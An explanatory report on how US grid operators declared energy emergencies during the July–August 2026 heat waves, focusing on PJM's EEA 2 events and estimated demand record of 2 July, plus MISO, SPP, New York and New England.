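# Grid Operator Emergency Warnings in the July–August 2026 US Heat Waves

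## How grid operators warn of a power shortage

In July and August 2026, heat waves drove electricity demand on several US power grids to record or near-record levels, and grid operators issued formal emergency warnings. In July, PJM Interconnection (PJM), whose territory runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) each reached the second of three national emergency levels. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) briefly reached the highest level on 20 July, but only for its western territory. Demand in Texas also broke the state's record, but its grid operator did not declare an emergency.

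The records show no blackouts ordered by an operator for lack of supply during the July emergencies. *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), a review for the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst, credits PJM's emergency procedures with avoiding them. *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* (McLaughlin, 2026), a Reuters article, reported that SPP had not had to order any. The evidence for MISO is less direct, but the emergency level it reached does not involve cutting off customers.

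### Balancing supply and load

A grid operator matches electricity supply to demand across a region and runs the region's wholesale market. It generally doesn't own the power plants or lines, and instead sends instructions to the companies that do. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. MISO covers parts of 15 central states and Manitoba, Canada. SPP covers the Plains from North Dakota to Louisiana, plus a separately balanced western area that includes part of Colorado. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of Texas, the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) for New York State, and ISO New England for the six New England states.

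Load is the demand for electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). Supply has to match load continuously because the wires store almost nothing. When load exceeds supply, spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the grid's alternating current drops below the US standard of 60 cycles a second. If it drops far enough, protective equipment automatically disconnects customers and power plants, and each lost plant makes the shortage worse. Batteries can fill a gap, but only until they run down. An operator that cannot close the gap any other way resorts to load shedding, which means telling utilities to cut power to some customers, usually in rotation, so that the whole grid does not fail.

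A large plant can fail instantly, while a replacement may take half an hour or much longer to start. Operators therefore hold contingency reserves, spare capacity that can replace a large plant or line at short notice. Some of this capacity comes from generators already running in step with the grid. MISO calls this part spinning reserves, and PJM calls it synchronized reserves. Operators use these reserves routinely. For example, PJM (2026) recorded in its July operations log that it called on all its synchronized reserves for eight minutes on 21 July and seven minutes on 22 July, with no energy emergency in force on either day. The situation becomes serious when an operator cannot replenish its reserves.

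Operators can also reduce demand by calling on customers who have agreed in advance to cut their electricity use for pay, an arrangement known as demand response. PJM groups these customers by the notice they need, which is 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The 120-minute group would respond too late if PJM waited for a shortage to begin, so PJM can call on demand response before it declares an emergency. On 2 July it called the 120-minute group at 11:30 a.m., five and a half hours before it moved to the second emergency level.

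Net load is load minus wind and solar output, and the remaining power plants, batteries and imports must cover it. On a hot evening, net load can keep climbing after load has peaked, because solar output falls while air conditioners are still running. On 19 July, SPP issued an advisory for its western area, citing high load, possible plant outages, and low output from wind and other variable sources "leading into peak hours".

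### From weather alert to EEA 3

The lowest-level warnings include no requests to the public. According to a PJM fact sheet, the operator normally issues a Hot Weather Alert one or two days before forecast 90-degree weather so that plant and transmission staff can prepare. The American Public Power Association's *PJM Issues Hot Weather Alerts* describes this as a routine procedure. PJM gave five days' notice before the first July heat wave, posting an alert on 25 June for the period starting on 30 June. The same day, it recalled power plants from maintenance. Owners had until 29 June to finish the work. After that, PJM would count a plant still under maintenance as on a forced outage, the term for an unplanned loss of all or part of a plant's output.

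SPP's *Emergency Communications Channels and Procedures* (2025) sets out three steps at this stage. SPP issues a weather advisory for extreme weather, and a resource advisory for severe weather, significant outages or uncertain forecasts of wind and load. Under a conservative operations advisory, SPP may postpone maintenance and start plants that need long notice. The American Public Power Association (2026) noted that SPP classes this advisory as a stable operating condition. SPP kept a conservative operations advisory in force over its western area for more than two weeks from 20 July.

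MISO's warning levels appear in its *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026). MISO also uses weather alerts and conservative operations, and it adds a capacity advisory when it forecasts a shortage within the next few days. The Maximum Generation Warning ranks above these and is for a forecast shortfall in the reserve margin. Under this warning, MISO can start plants it otherwise keeps for emergencies and cut "non-firm" exports (sales to neighbors that it has the right to cancel) without declaring an energy emergency.

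The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the bulk power system, defines three national levels of Energy Emergency Alert (EEA). The US Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37 Regarding Specified and Backup Generation Resources* (2026) quotes the rules for declaring them. A balancing authority keeps supply and load matched within its area. A reliability coordinator oversees a wider area and is the only body that may declare an EEA, either on its own initiative or at a balancing authority's request. It may declare whichever level is needed without going through the lower ones first. SPP holds both roles for its region. *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts* (Montalbano, 2026), published by a Colorado think tank, gives a timeline in which SPP went from EEA 1 to EEA 3 in 29 minutes on 20 July.

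At EEA 1, the operator has committed every available resource to serving load, firm sales and reserves, and is worried about maintaining its contingency reserves. It has already cut the exports it can cancel. MISO can order plants into their emergency operating ranges, above the output they normally offer, and it sets a minimum for emergency prices.

At EEA 2 the operator can no longer meet its expected energy needs from supply alone and has begun managing load, though it can still hold the minimum contingency reserve. Operators have their widest set of tools at this level. MISO can call on customers and on-site generators that are obliged to help in emergencies, buy emergency power from outside, seek waivers of environmental limits on plants, and have local utilities appeal to the public. PJM can also order a 5% voltage reduction on local distribution lines, which lowers consumption without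 disconnecting anyone. SPP must arrange a public appeal for conservation at EEA 2. Households usually first hear of a shortage at this level. *Columbia urges residents to use less power after ‘Energy Emergency Alert’ issued* (Shiner, 2026) reported a Missouri city's request for conservation during MISO's EEA 2 on 15 July.

At EEA 3, the operator cannot maintain the minimum contingency reserve, and cutting off firm load (customers who have not agreed to be interrupted) is imminent or under way. The standard requires a balancing authority to bring every available generator online and activate its demand response before requesting EEA 3.

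MISO and PJM announce the three levels under their own names:

| National level | Condition | MISO's name | PJM's main messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All resources committed, reserves at risk | Maximum Generation Event Step 1 | Maximum Generation Emergency/Load Management Alert |
| EEA 2 | Load management in use, minimum reserves intact | Maximum Generation Event Step 2 | Emergency Load Management Reduction Action; Voltage Reduction Action |
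| EEA 3 | Minimum reserves lost, firm load cuts imminent or in progress | Maximum Generation Event Step 3 | Manual Load Dump Warning; Manual Load Dump Action |

The phrase "maximum generation" does not reliably indicate how severe a shortage is. In MISO, a Maximum Generation Warning ranks below EEA 1, while a Maximum Generation Event can be any of the three EEA levels. In PJM, a Maximum Generation Alert (the usual short name) always means EEA 1. PJM can also issue a Maximum Generation Emergency Action, which orders plants to run above their normal economic maximum. PJM's list of emergency messages assigns it no EEA level.

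### Why EEA 3 is not yet a blackout

A grid at EEA 3 may still be serving every customer, but its operator is using reserves to meet current load and has too little left to cover another failure. SPP lists load shedding as a separate step after EEA 3 and describes it as a last resort. PJM attaches EEA 3 to both the Manual Load Dump Warning and the action that follows it, so PJM could be at the highest level without disconnecting anyone. The NERC standard similarly refers to emergency actions that "may include Load shedding". In the summer of 2026, some operators could also direct large customers, such as data centers, to switch to their own backup generators at this stage. They could do so under federal orders described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) and under later orders for SPP.

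For example, a hypothetical grid has 50,000 MW of capacity and must keep 2,000 MW in contingency reserve. On a hot afternoon, its load is 44,000 MW.

| Time | Plants out (MW) | Available supply (MW) | Load (MW) | Left over (MW) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 2,000 | 48,000 | 44,000 | 4,000 | Normal |
| 3 p.m. | 4,000 | 46,000 | 44,000 | 2,000 | EEA 1 |
| 4 p.m. | 5,500 | 44,500 | 42,500 | 2,000 | EEA 2 |
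| 5 p.m. | 6,700 | 43,300 | 42,500 | 800 | EEA 3 |

By 3 p.m. the spare capacity exactly equals the required reserve, and the operator has nothing else to commit. At 4 p.m. further failures would leave only 500 MW, so the operator calls on 1,500 MW of demand response, which cuts load and restores the reserve to 2,000 MW. At 5 p.m. another 1,200 MW of plant fails. With the demand response already in use, the reserve falls to 800 MW and the grid is at EEA 3, though it still serves all 42,500 MW of remaining load.

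If another 1,000 MW of generation fails, supply will be 200 MW short of load. The operator will have to shed at least that much load, and probably more to rebuild some reserve. If nothing else fails and load falls by 1,200 MW as the evening cools, the reserve will return to its minimum and the operator can move back down the levels. A drop in wind or solar output would move this grid up the levels just as a plant failure does.

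### Alerts for tomorrow and actions today

Some declarations are forecasts. PJM's *Maximum Generation Emergency/Load Management Alert* (2026), posted at 3:26 p.m. on 14 July, put the region under EEA 1 for all of 15 July, starting at 12:01 a.m., when load is low and there is normally no shortage. PJM uses the alert to tell plant owners that it may need their emergency output later in the day and to ask how soon they could bring back units on planned outages. When PJM issued alerts of this kind in May, PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection* (2026) relayed that they also notify neighboring grids that PJM may cut its exports.

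An action, unlike an alert, is an instruction for current conditions. PJM had EEA 1 alerts in force on five days in July but moved to EEA 2 on only two of them, for 4 hours on 2 July and 6 hours 45 minutes on 3 July. Counting alert days therefore makes the month look worse than counting hours of emergency action.

MISO's declaration for 15 July fell between the two. NMPP Energy's *[MISO] Updated* (2026) carried the notice at 10:15 a.m., for a Step 1 event due to start at 2 p.m. Central time. MISO was at EEA 2 later that afternoon.

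### Regional shortages and local failures

Heat can also cause outages when the region as a whole has enough power. NYISO issued an energy watch on 1 July as its reserves shrank, and the state's grid came through the heat wave largely without incident. But E&E News reported in *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* that Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, had to shut off electricity to 9,800 customers because of the heat.

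Electric current heats the cables and transformers that carry it, and they lose that heat slowly on hot days. Several hot nights in a row give them little chance to cool, and their insulation can then fail. A utility may switch off part of a neighborhood network to protect the equipment. More generation elsewhere would not help, because the problem is in the last few miles of wire.

A large area can run short of power when the high-voltage transmission lines into it are full, even if another part of the region has power to spare. PJM labels its messages about this "Transmission Security" to distinguish them from a "Capacity Emergency", in which the whole region is short. It used the transmission label on 2 and 3 July for the area around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia. PJM also issues local load relief warnings, which tell a single transmission owner that it might have to shed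 load in its own area if a particular piece of equipment fails. These warnings are routine. PJM issued 102 of the standard version between 1 and 28 July.

### The summer's main dates to early August

Times are Eastern unless the entry gives another zone.

- **30 June:** MISO's load reaches 121 GW; the Department of Energy issues two emergency orders for PJM.
- **1 July:** PJM is at EEA 1, and NYISO issues its energy watch.
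- **2 July:** PJM is at EEA 2 from 5 to 9 p.m.; S&P Global later reports an estimated record peak of 168,158 MW, with demand response added back in.
- **3 July:** PJM is at EEA 2 from 2 to 8:45 p.m.
- **14 July:** The Department of Energy issues a further order for PJM, covering 14–21 July.
- **15 July:** MISO's central and north regions are at EEA 2 from 4 to 8 p.m. Central time, by the Missouri city's account; PJM is at EEA 1.
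- **16 July:** PJM is at EEA 1 again.
- **20 July:** SPP declares EEA 3 for its western area at about 6 p.m. and lowers the level a couple of hours later.
- **26 July:** The Department of Energy issues an order for all of SPP, running to 3 August.
- **27 July:** SPP's load reaches 56.553 GW, above its 2023 record, according to Micek (2026).
- **6 August:** SPP's extended advisory for its western area is due to end at midnight Central time, as the day begins.

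## PJM, 1–4 July: record demand in the mid-Atlantic

Load on the PJM grid reached an estimated 168,158 MW on the evening of 2 July, which would break the record set in August 2006. The figure is an estimate because it includes power that customers would have used if PJM had not paid them to cut back. PJM was short of supply across its whole region that evening and took emergency measures again the next day, partly because far more power plants than usual were out of service. Separately, transmission lines could not carry enough power into the area around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia.

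### PJM's forecast for the summer

On 7 May, PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* put the likely summer peak at about 156,400 MW. PJM had roughly 180,200 MW of generating capacity to meet it, plus 7,800 MW of contracted demand response. The outlook also gave a "90/10" forecast of 169,100 MW, which load has about a one-in-ten chance of exceeding in a given summer.

PJM's 24,000 MW of capacity above expected load had to cover reserves as well as outages, since some plants are always out of service. In its study to prepare for the summer, PJM (2026) assumed that 12,767 MW of generation would be out and used a higher load of 163,291 MW, the sum of the peaks of PJM's zones as if they all fell in the same hour. On those assumptions, PJM would have about 4,200 MW left over before any exports. PJM expected this to be adequate but said that it might need demand response to meet load and reserve requirements,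 and that "good generation performance" would be key.

PJM also said it would have less power to send to its neighbors in an emergency. Michael Bryson, its senior vice president for operations, blamed the tighter margins on data centers, which were adding load faster than new power plants were coming online.

The expected peak assumes typical summer weather, so demand can easily exceed it during a severe heat wave. This happened in 2025, when PJM forecast a summer peak of about 154,000 MW and load then rose above 161,000 MW during a June heat wave, according to the American Public Power Association.

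### 25 June to 1 July: preparations and the first alert

PJM began preparing almost a week before the heat reached the East Coast. It recalled power plants from maintenance on 25 June and announced on 29 June that it had asked the Department of Energy for permission to use large customers' backup generators. The department approved that request on 30 June, along with another to let power plants exceed the limits in their emission permits.

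At 11:12 a.m. on 30 June, PJM declared EEA 1 for all of 1 July. Two hours later it issued a local warning for northern Virginia, where a line near Gainesville could overload if another piece of equipment failed. PJM kept that warning in force until 11:30 p.m. on 3 July.

PJM did not use demand response on 1 July, even though load was already about 5 GW above the expected summer peak. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski 2026), a review by PJM's senior manager of dispatch, lists a peak of 161.6 GW for the day, with 14,856 MW of generation out. At 4:18 p.m. PJM issued another EEA 1 alert, for 2 July.

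### 2 July: from demand response to EEA 2

The heat was worst on Thursday, 2 July. PJM's average regional temperature, weighted by electricity use, reached 97°F that day, the highest PJM has recorded, and its combined measure of heat and humidity also set a record. Philadelphia reached 102°F, and on its warmest night of the heat wave the temperature did not fall below 83°F. On the morning of 2 July, DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power* that PJM was forecasting record demand.

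The table shows when PJM issued and lifted its main measures on 2 and 3 July, in Eastern time. Each demand response period runs from the first call to the last release.

| Measure | Area | 2 July | 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emergency demand response | Whole region | 11:30 a.m.–9:30 p.m. | 11 a.m.–9 p.m. |
| EEA 2 and emergency demand response | Whole region | 5–9 p.m. | 2–8:45 p.m. |
| Maximum Generation Emergency Action | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:18–8:40 p.m. | – |
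| Backup generator warning | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion (2 July); Dominion only (3 July) | 5:32–8:20 p.m. | 5:22–7:50 p.m. |
| Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones | 5:36–8:30 p.m. | – |
| Local Maximum Generation Emergency Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones | – | 5:03–7:50 p.m. |

PJM first called on the customers who needed the most notice. It contacted the 120-minute group at 11:30 a.m. and the 60-minute group at 12:30 p.m., and both had to cut their use by 1:30 p.m. It called on the 30-minute group at 3:45 p.m. in the eastern zones and at 4:45 p.m. in the western zones. The last call is missing from PJM's operations log but appears in its *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026).

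PJM had therefore already called on all its pre-emergency customers when some power plants failed at around 5 p.m. The Reuters report *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs as electricity use* (McLaughlin, 2026) described a "sharp and sudden drop" in generation, which forced PJM to turn to expensive standby plants. Neither PJM's public statements nor the report gave the size of the loss.

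PJM declared EEA 2 at 5 p.m., which gave it access to a second kind of demand response. This "emergency" demand response comes from customers whose permits let them run their own generators only once an EEA 2 is in force (Baker, 2026, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*). PJM classes all other contracted reductions as "pre-emergency". The emergency customers had joined a paid program, and PJM could call on them without using the federal order on data centers' backup generators.

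After the declaration, these customers still had 30, 60 or 120 minutes to respond, depending on their group, which put their deadlines at 5:30, 6 and 7 p.m. Load peaked at 5:55 p.m., when only the 30-minute group's deadline had passed.

The later groups could still help because demand on the remaining power plants peaked after total load did. Net load was 148,990 MW when total load peaked at 5:55 p.m., then rose by about 4,500 MW to 153,498 MW as solar output faded. Releasing demand response as soon as total load began to fall would have made the peak in net load worse. PJM kept EEA 2 in force until 9 p.m.

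PJM took three more steps between 5:18 and 5:36 p.m. In the first, the Maximum Generation Emergency Action, it ordered plants in the eastern part of the region to run above their normal maximum. In the second, it warned large customers there that they might have to switch to backup generators. In the third, the Deploy All Resources Action, it ordered plants in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones to go to full emergency output and any idle plant to start as soon as possible. PJM also told the local companies to consider public appeals for conservation.

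PJM issued the warning but never ordered data centers to switch to their generators. Jeffrey Shields, a PJM spokesperson, told E&E News that the operator had not used its authority to require the switch. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, incorrectly wrote that PJM had asked data centers to supply themselves during the peak.

PJM lifted these measures one by one between 8:20 and 9:30 p.m. Fifteen minutes after releasing its last demand response customers, it was sharing 136 MW of reserves with New York's grid operator.

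### 3 and 4 July: a second EEA 2, then storms

On 3 July PJM called the 120-minute and 60-minute groups at 11 a.m. and declared EEA 2 at 2 p.m., three hours earlier in the day than on 2 July. PJM said it acted early to build up reserves before the evening peak, according to the American Public Power Association. The second declaration was therefore more of a precaution than the first, which had coincided with a sudden loss of plants.

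In Dajewski's table, load peaked at 159.4 GW on 3 July, about 9 GW below the estimate for the previous day. But PJM had 18,071 MW of generation out of service, and Washington and Philadelphia both reached 102°F. In the early evening, PJM ordered extra output in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones and issued a second backup generator warning, this time only for Dominion.

PJM let the region-wide EEA 1 expire at midnight. It kept a local alert in place on 4 July for the same three zones, telling demand response companies there that it might need them. That alert ended at 9 p.m.

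Storms and the holiday weekend ended the emergency. Severe thunderstorms cooled the region on 4 and 5 July, and many businesses were closed for Independence Day. PJM noted in its *Markets Report* (2026) that 4 July was cooler and rainier in the west than forecast, so load was lower than expected. Supply had not recovered by then. Forced outages on 3 July were within about 300 MW of their 2 July level, and they stayed above 18 GW through 4 July.

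### Did 2 July set a record?

News reports used different measures of load and so disagreed about whether PJM had broken its demand record. E&E News called the 2 July peak the second-highest ever, and FactSet wrote that demand "fell short" of a new high, but Micek, at S&P Global, reported an estimated all-time record.

| Figure (MW) | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 162,713 | The highest load at any instant on 2 July, with demand response in use |
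| 168,158 | Estimated unrestricted peak for 5–6 p.m. on 2 July |
| 165,563 | PJM's usual figure for the record of 2 August 2006 |
| 166,929 | PJM's figure for the 2006 record in its January 2026 load forecast |

The first figure is the load the grid had to serve. It is 2,850 MW below the 2006 record, and it isn't clearly the second-highest peak either, since PJM's list of earlier peaks includes one of 163,853 MW in 2011. But demand response was reducing load at the time. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) defines the unrestricted peak as the peak before any reduction from load management or lower voltage, so it includes the load that demand response removed. That makes it the better guide to how much power customers wanted, and so to how much supply the region needs.

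PJM's estimate depends on how much demand response it received. The companies that enroll customers had told PJM to expect reductions of about 6,113 MW on 2 July and 5,037 MW on 3 July, estimates they made before anyone had checked the meters. Subtracting 6,113 MW from the unrestricted peak leaves an average of 162,045 MW for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m., slightly below the instantaneous peak, as expected for an hourly average.

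PJM's record stands if customers delivered at least about 58% of the expected reduction, because load before the adjustment was about 3,500 MW below the usually cited 2006 figure.

The higher 2006 figure may be the fairer comparison if PJM calculated it on the unrestricted basis, as the source suggests. To meet that stricter test, customers would have needed to deliver about 80% of what the companies had promised.

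The 2006 record has also changed over time because PJM recalculates it when utilities join, as if they had always been members. Hanger (2011), in *PJM Heats Up Record Peak Demand*, gave the record as 158,448 MW, about 7,100 MW below the current figure.

Dan Lockwood, a PJM spokesperson, said on 10 July that confirming the record would take 60 days, until about the end of August. The companies had until 14 September to submit the meter data used to judge their performance. PJM does not appear to have announced the result since. Demand probably set a record, but the figure is still an estimate.

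Either way, load was far above the expected peak. The unrestricted estimate exceeded the 156,400 MW forecast by nearly 12,000 MW, or 7.5%, and came within about 1,000 MW of the one-in-ten case. PJM had planned for load this high, but not for so many power plants to be out at the same time.

### Missing power plants and emergency supply

At the 2 July peak, 18,363 MW of generation was out, and the total ranged from 18.1 to 19.4 GW over 2–4 July. Outages had averaged 12.8 GW on the ten highest-load summer days of the previous three years. The total at the peak was about 5.6 GW above that average, a difference almost as large as all the demand response that PJM called. With ordinary outages, supply would probably still have been tight that evening, but PJM would have had much less need for emergency measures.

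Setting the pre-summer study beside the evening of 2 July shows how much both load and outages mattered.

| (MW) | Pre-summer study | 2 July peak |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 180,219 | 180,219 |
| Generation out | 12,767 | 18,363 |
| Load before demand response | 163,291 | 168,158 |
| Left over | 4,161 | −6,302 |

This rough balance ignores imports and exports, reserves, and the difference between wind and solar farms' rated capacity and their output that evening. But it suggests why PJM used all its available resources. The shortfall is about the size of the expected demand response, and higher outages account for slightly more than half of the change from the study.

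Dajewski grouped the outages by causes that included equipment failures, environmental limits and outside air temperature. Hot air is thinner, so a gas turbine draws in less of it and produces less power. Heat can therefore reduce supply on the same afternoon that it raises air-conditioning load.

Gas provided most of the extra power as load rose toward the evening. FactSet found that gas plants produced more than 70 GW at the 2 July peak, over 40% of the total, while nuclear and coal output stayed level through the day. Coal output had already risen from 14.3 to 24.2 GW in a week, according to *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a chart from the energy research group EPRINC. On the same chart, gas rose from 43.6 to 55.0 GW, while wind and solar stayed at 7.5 GW. EPRINC's gas figure is lower than FactSet's, probably because it doesn't isolate the evening peak.

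Some of these plants could keep running only because of the federal emission order, which covered 594 generating units with about 20.4 GW of capacity. Owners reported that 94 of the units, with about 3.25 GW of capacity, exceeded their permit limits for a total of 1,107 hours, an average of nearly 12 hours per unit. Without the order, PJM could have lost up to 1.5 times as much supply as it gained from demand response on 2 July, although some of the 94 units may not have been over their limits at the peak.

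PJM also kept more power for its own region by curtailing roughly 26,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) of exports during the heat wave. About 4,000 MWh of this was firm, meaning the buyers had paid for delivery that PJM would normally protect. Hanson noted that the cuts made PJM a net importer for part of 3 and 4 July. PJM has usually been an exporter in extreme weather, so its neighbors lost a source of help while some of them were also short of power.

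### The bottleneck around Washington and northern Virginia

CBRE, a real estate company, said Baltimore and Washington depend on imported power and lack enough transmission to bring it from western PJM. Dominion's zone, which covers much of Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

The main limit was on the AP South interface, a group of high-voltage lines that carry power from the west toward Virginia and Maryland. Such a limit can be lower than the power flow that would overheat the lines. If too much power flows across the interface, voltage on the receiving side can collapse after a single failure, and the outage can spread. More power plants or lower demand east of the interface can solve that problem, but more plants west of it can't.

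PJM curtailed about 12,200 MWh of imports over the heat wave through transmission loading relief, a national procedure for cutting power trades that add to the flow on an overloaded line. It turned this power away during a shortage, presumably because the power would have crossed lines that were already full.

PJM issued 28 standard local load relief warnings on 2 July, 14 of them for Dominion's territory. Several involved equipment at or near the Loudoun substation in northern Virginia. For all 14, PJM noted that it had no generation or switching available to relieve the equipment, so the remaining remedy was to cut off local customers.

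These problems lasted longer than the regional shortage. PJM warned about the Gainesville line before the first EEA 1 took effect, and again on 4, 5 and 6 July, when no energy emergency was in force. The EEA declarations therefore don't measure how long northern Virginia was under strain.

The regional capacity shortage and the local transmission problem overlapped on 2 July. Plant failures in the east reduced supply for the whole region and increased the amount of power the eastern zones had to import. PJM's Maximum Generation Emergency Action reflects this overlap, because the operator labeled it a capacity emergency but applied it only to the mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas. PJM labeled the backup generator warnings and the Deploy All Resources Action as transmission-related. So it issued the EEA 2 mainly because of the regional shortage, and warned data centers because of the local problem.

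### Prices

Buyers were already expecting a shortage the day before. Most power in PJM is sold in a day-ahead market, where the price at PJM's western trading hub for the peak hours of 2 July reached $479.27 per MWh. Micek reported that this was the highest on record for a summer day, though well below the $890.01 reached during a winter storm in January.

Real-time prices differ by location because when a transmission line is full, PJM has to use more expensive plants on the far side. According to FactSet, prices for 1–3 July averaged $348 per MWh across PJM and $467 in Dominion's zone. The most expensive hour reached $1,870 across PJM and more than $2,120 in Dominion's zone. McLaughlin reported prices above $2,500 in the same area, compared with about $40 normally, and attributed the surge mostly to congested lines.

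An overloaded line can set such prices by itself, even if no power plant costs $2,000 per MWh to run, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets. If no generator can relieve the line, PJM may let the flow exceed its limit and apply a penalty to the price, by default $2,000 per MWh. The penalty is a form of shortage pricing, which signals that power is scarce in a particular place.

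Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, objected to how PJM was using the penalty. PJM often lowers a line's limit by about 5% in its dispatch software, so the penalty applies before the line reaches its full rating. The monitor judged penalties based on these reduced limits incorrect about 94% of the time. In the first half of 2026, they contributed more to the rise in energy prices than fuel did. The monitor's results end in June, so they don't show how much of the July spike came from penalties on lines below their full rating.

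Energy prices averaged $102 per MWh in July, up from $59 in July 2025. PJM applied region-wide or local shortage pricing in 41 five-minute intervals, or nearly three and a half hours. Wholesale power, including capacity and transmission, cost $10.19 billion, compared with $6.48 billion in June. These monthly figures also cover the second heat wave, in the middle of July.

### PJM's own review

Dajewski presented PJM's review to its Operating Committee on 9 July. He said PJM had served a record load reliably, coordinated well with its members and neighbors, obtained the federal orders in time, and forecast load well on the record day. Mark Christie, a former federal energy regulator, told E&E News that he wanted to praise PJM and said this was "very rare" for him.

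The review warned about power plants as well as forecasting. Outages were above average, and PJM wanted better notice from owners whose plants were close to their emission limits. If PJM learns of a limit only that day, it may lose a plant it was counting on for the evening.

PJM also listed the holiday and "possible saturation" as uncertainties in its load forecasts. Saturation probably means that most air conditioners are already running at full power, so further warming adds little load. If this happens, a forecast based on milder days will overstate load in extreme heat. That may partly explain why record heat and humidity did not push load above the one-in-ten forecast, but one heat wave next to a holiday is not enough to tell.

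Dajewski was more worried about supply. "Our capacity position continues to be an area of concern," he told the committee, adding that PJM had used every available generator on 2 July. The review also highlighted the evening peak in net load, when PJM needs enough plants to replace solar and enough room on the lines to deliver their output. Both problems returned in two hot spells between 31 August and 18 September. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026) reported that conditions were tight just after sunset and that transmission limits again kept some power from reaching Washington, Maryland and Virginia.

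## New York and New England, 1–4 July: tight supply and local outages

The heat that pushed PJM to its estimated record on 2 July also covered New York and New England. Both regions' grid operators issued public alerts, but neither declared an energy emergency. Tens of thousands of customers in New York City lost power during the heat wave because of local equipment problems. NYISO, ISO New England and the city's utility attributed the strain to weather, high demand and equipment failures, and none cited data centers as a cause.

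### What the operators declared

NYISO bases its public alerts on the level of its operating reserves.

| NYISO alert | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Watch | Reserves forecast to stay below 2,620 MW for more than an hour | Not an emergency |
| Energy Warning | Reserves below 1,965 MW, with no recovery expected for at least 30 minutes | First level of emergency operations |
| Energy Emergency | Reserves below 1,310 MW, with no recovery expected for at least 30 minutes | Most critical level; controlled outages possible |

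NYISO issued only the lowest of these, the Energy Watch. In its 2 July notice, NYISO (2026) cited a decline in operating reserves but said the grid was operating normally and had enough resources to meet forecast demand. NYISO ended the watch the same day, once reserves returned to standard levels. Neither notice gives a time, so the exact length of the watch is unclear. E&E News dated the watch to Wednesday, 1 July, but NYISO's notices and later review all date it to Thursday, 2 July.

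New England's alert lasted longer. According to ISO New England's *Hot weather updates* (2026), the operator issued a precautionary Abnormal Conditions Alert for the whole region at 5 p.m. on 1 July and lifted it 53 hours later, at 10 p.m. on 3 July. ISO New England issued the alert because it expected tight supply on the evening of 2 July, and stated that the alert was "not a system emergency".

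### Load against the forecasts

Load peaked on 2 July in both regions, below the most recent forecasts and well below the all-time records.

| (MW) | New York | New England |
|---|---|---|
| Expected summer peak, normal weather | 31,578 | 25,228 |
| Forecast for 2 July | 31,730 (made 29 June); 32,410 (made 1 July) | 25,850 (made 30 June) |
| Actual peak, 2 July | 31,097 | 25,351 |
| All-time record | 33,956 (2013) | 28,130 (2006) |

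NYISO first forecast peak demand for 2 July on 29 June, and raised the forecast by 680 MW two days later. The actual peak, between 6 and 7 p.m., was 1,313 MW below the higher figure. Demand response probably explains about half of the gap. In the review *July 2026 Heatwave*, Markham (2026), NYISO's vice president of operations, estimated that customers were cutting their use by 704 MW at the time. The approaching holiday may explain some of the rest. Markham estimated that business closures lowered demand by about 600 MW on 3 July, but could not tell how much they lowered it on 2 July.

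New York's average high reached 95.1°F on 2 July, above the 92°F assumed in the summer forecast. 3 July was the state's hottest day since July 2011 by NYISO's index of temperature and humidity, which follows load more closely than temperature alone.

Solar panels on customers' own property also held down the load that the grid had to serve. Markham's figures show how they moved the peak into the evening:

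| 2 July (MW) | 3–4 p.m. | 6–7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' total use before solar and demand response | 34,450 | 33,016 |
| Customers' own solar output | 4,227 | 1,215 |
| Estimated demand response | 646 | 704 |
| Load on the grid | 29,577 | 31,097 |

Customers' total use fell by 1,434 MW over those three hours, but their solar output fell by 3,012 MW, so load on the grid rose by about 1,500 MW. Including the use met by customers' own solar, New York's peak came within 379 MW of its 2013 high, though the peak load on the grid was 760 MW below that of June 2025.

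### The lines and plants New York lost

New York entered the summer with little spare supply. T&D World's *NYISO Warns of Declining Summer Reliability Margins Amid Rising Demand* (2026) reported that NYISO expected to have 34,615 MW available. Expected peak demand and the normal reserve of 2,620 MW would take up all but 417 MW of that, the smallest margin in recent history and less than the output of one large power plant.

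Markham reported that forced outages of plants and lines exceeded planning assumptions downstate, the area that takes in New York City, Long Island and the lower Hudson Valley. This area uses most of the state's power but is far from much of its generation. It therefore depends on lines from the north. Two of those lines were out for part of the heat wave, as was a third line within New York City:

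- **Champlain Hudson Power Express**, a new 1,250 MW line that carries hydropower from Quebec directly into New York City, was out from 4:50 a.m. on 1 July until noon on 2 July, and failed again at 8:02 a.m. on 4 July.
- **Knickerbocker–Pleasant Valley**, a 345-kilovolt line into the lower Hudson Valley, went out three times between the evening of 30 June and 2 July.
- **Gowanus–Goethals**, a 345-kilovolt line between Brooklyn and Staten Island, was out from 24 June until 3 a.m. on 2 July.

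All three were out at once for more than four hours on the afternoon of 1 July. All were back by 2 p.m. on 2 July, before the evening peak. *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an analysis by the energy data company Grid Status, traced the first Champlain Hudson outage to the Quebec side of the border and found the line at full output by 3 p.m. on 2 July. That probably helped reserves recover, although NYISO did not give a cause when it ended the watch.

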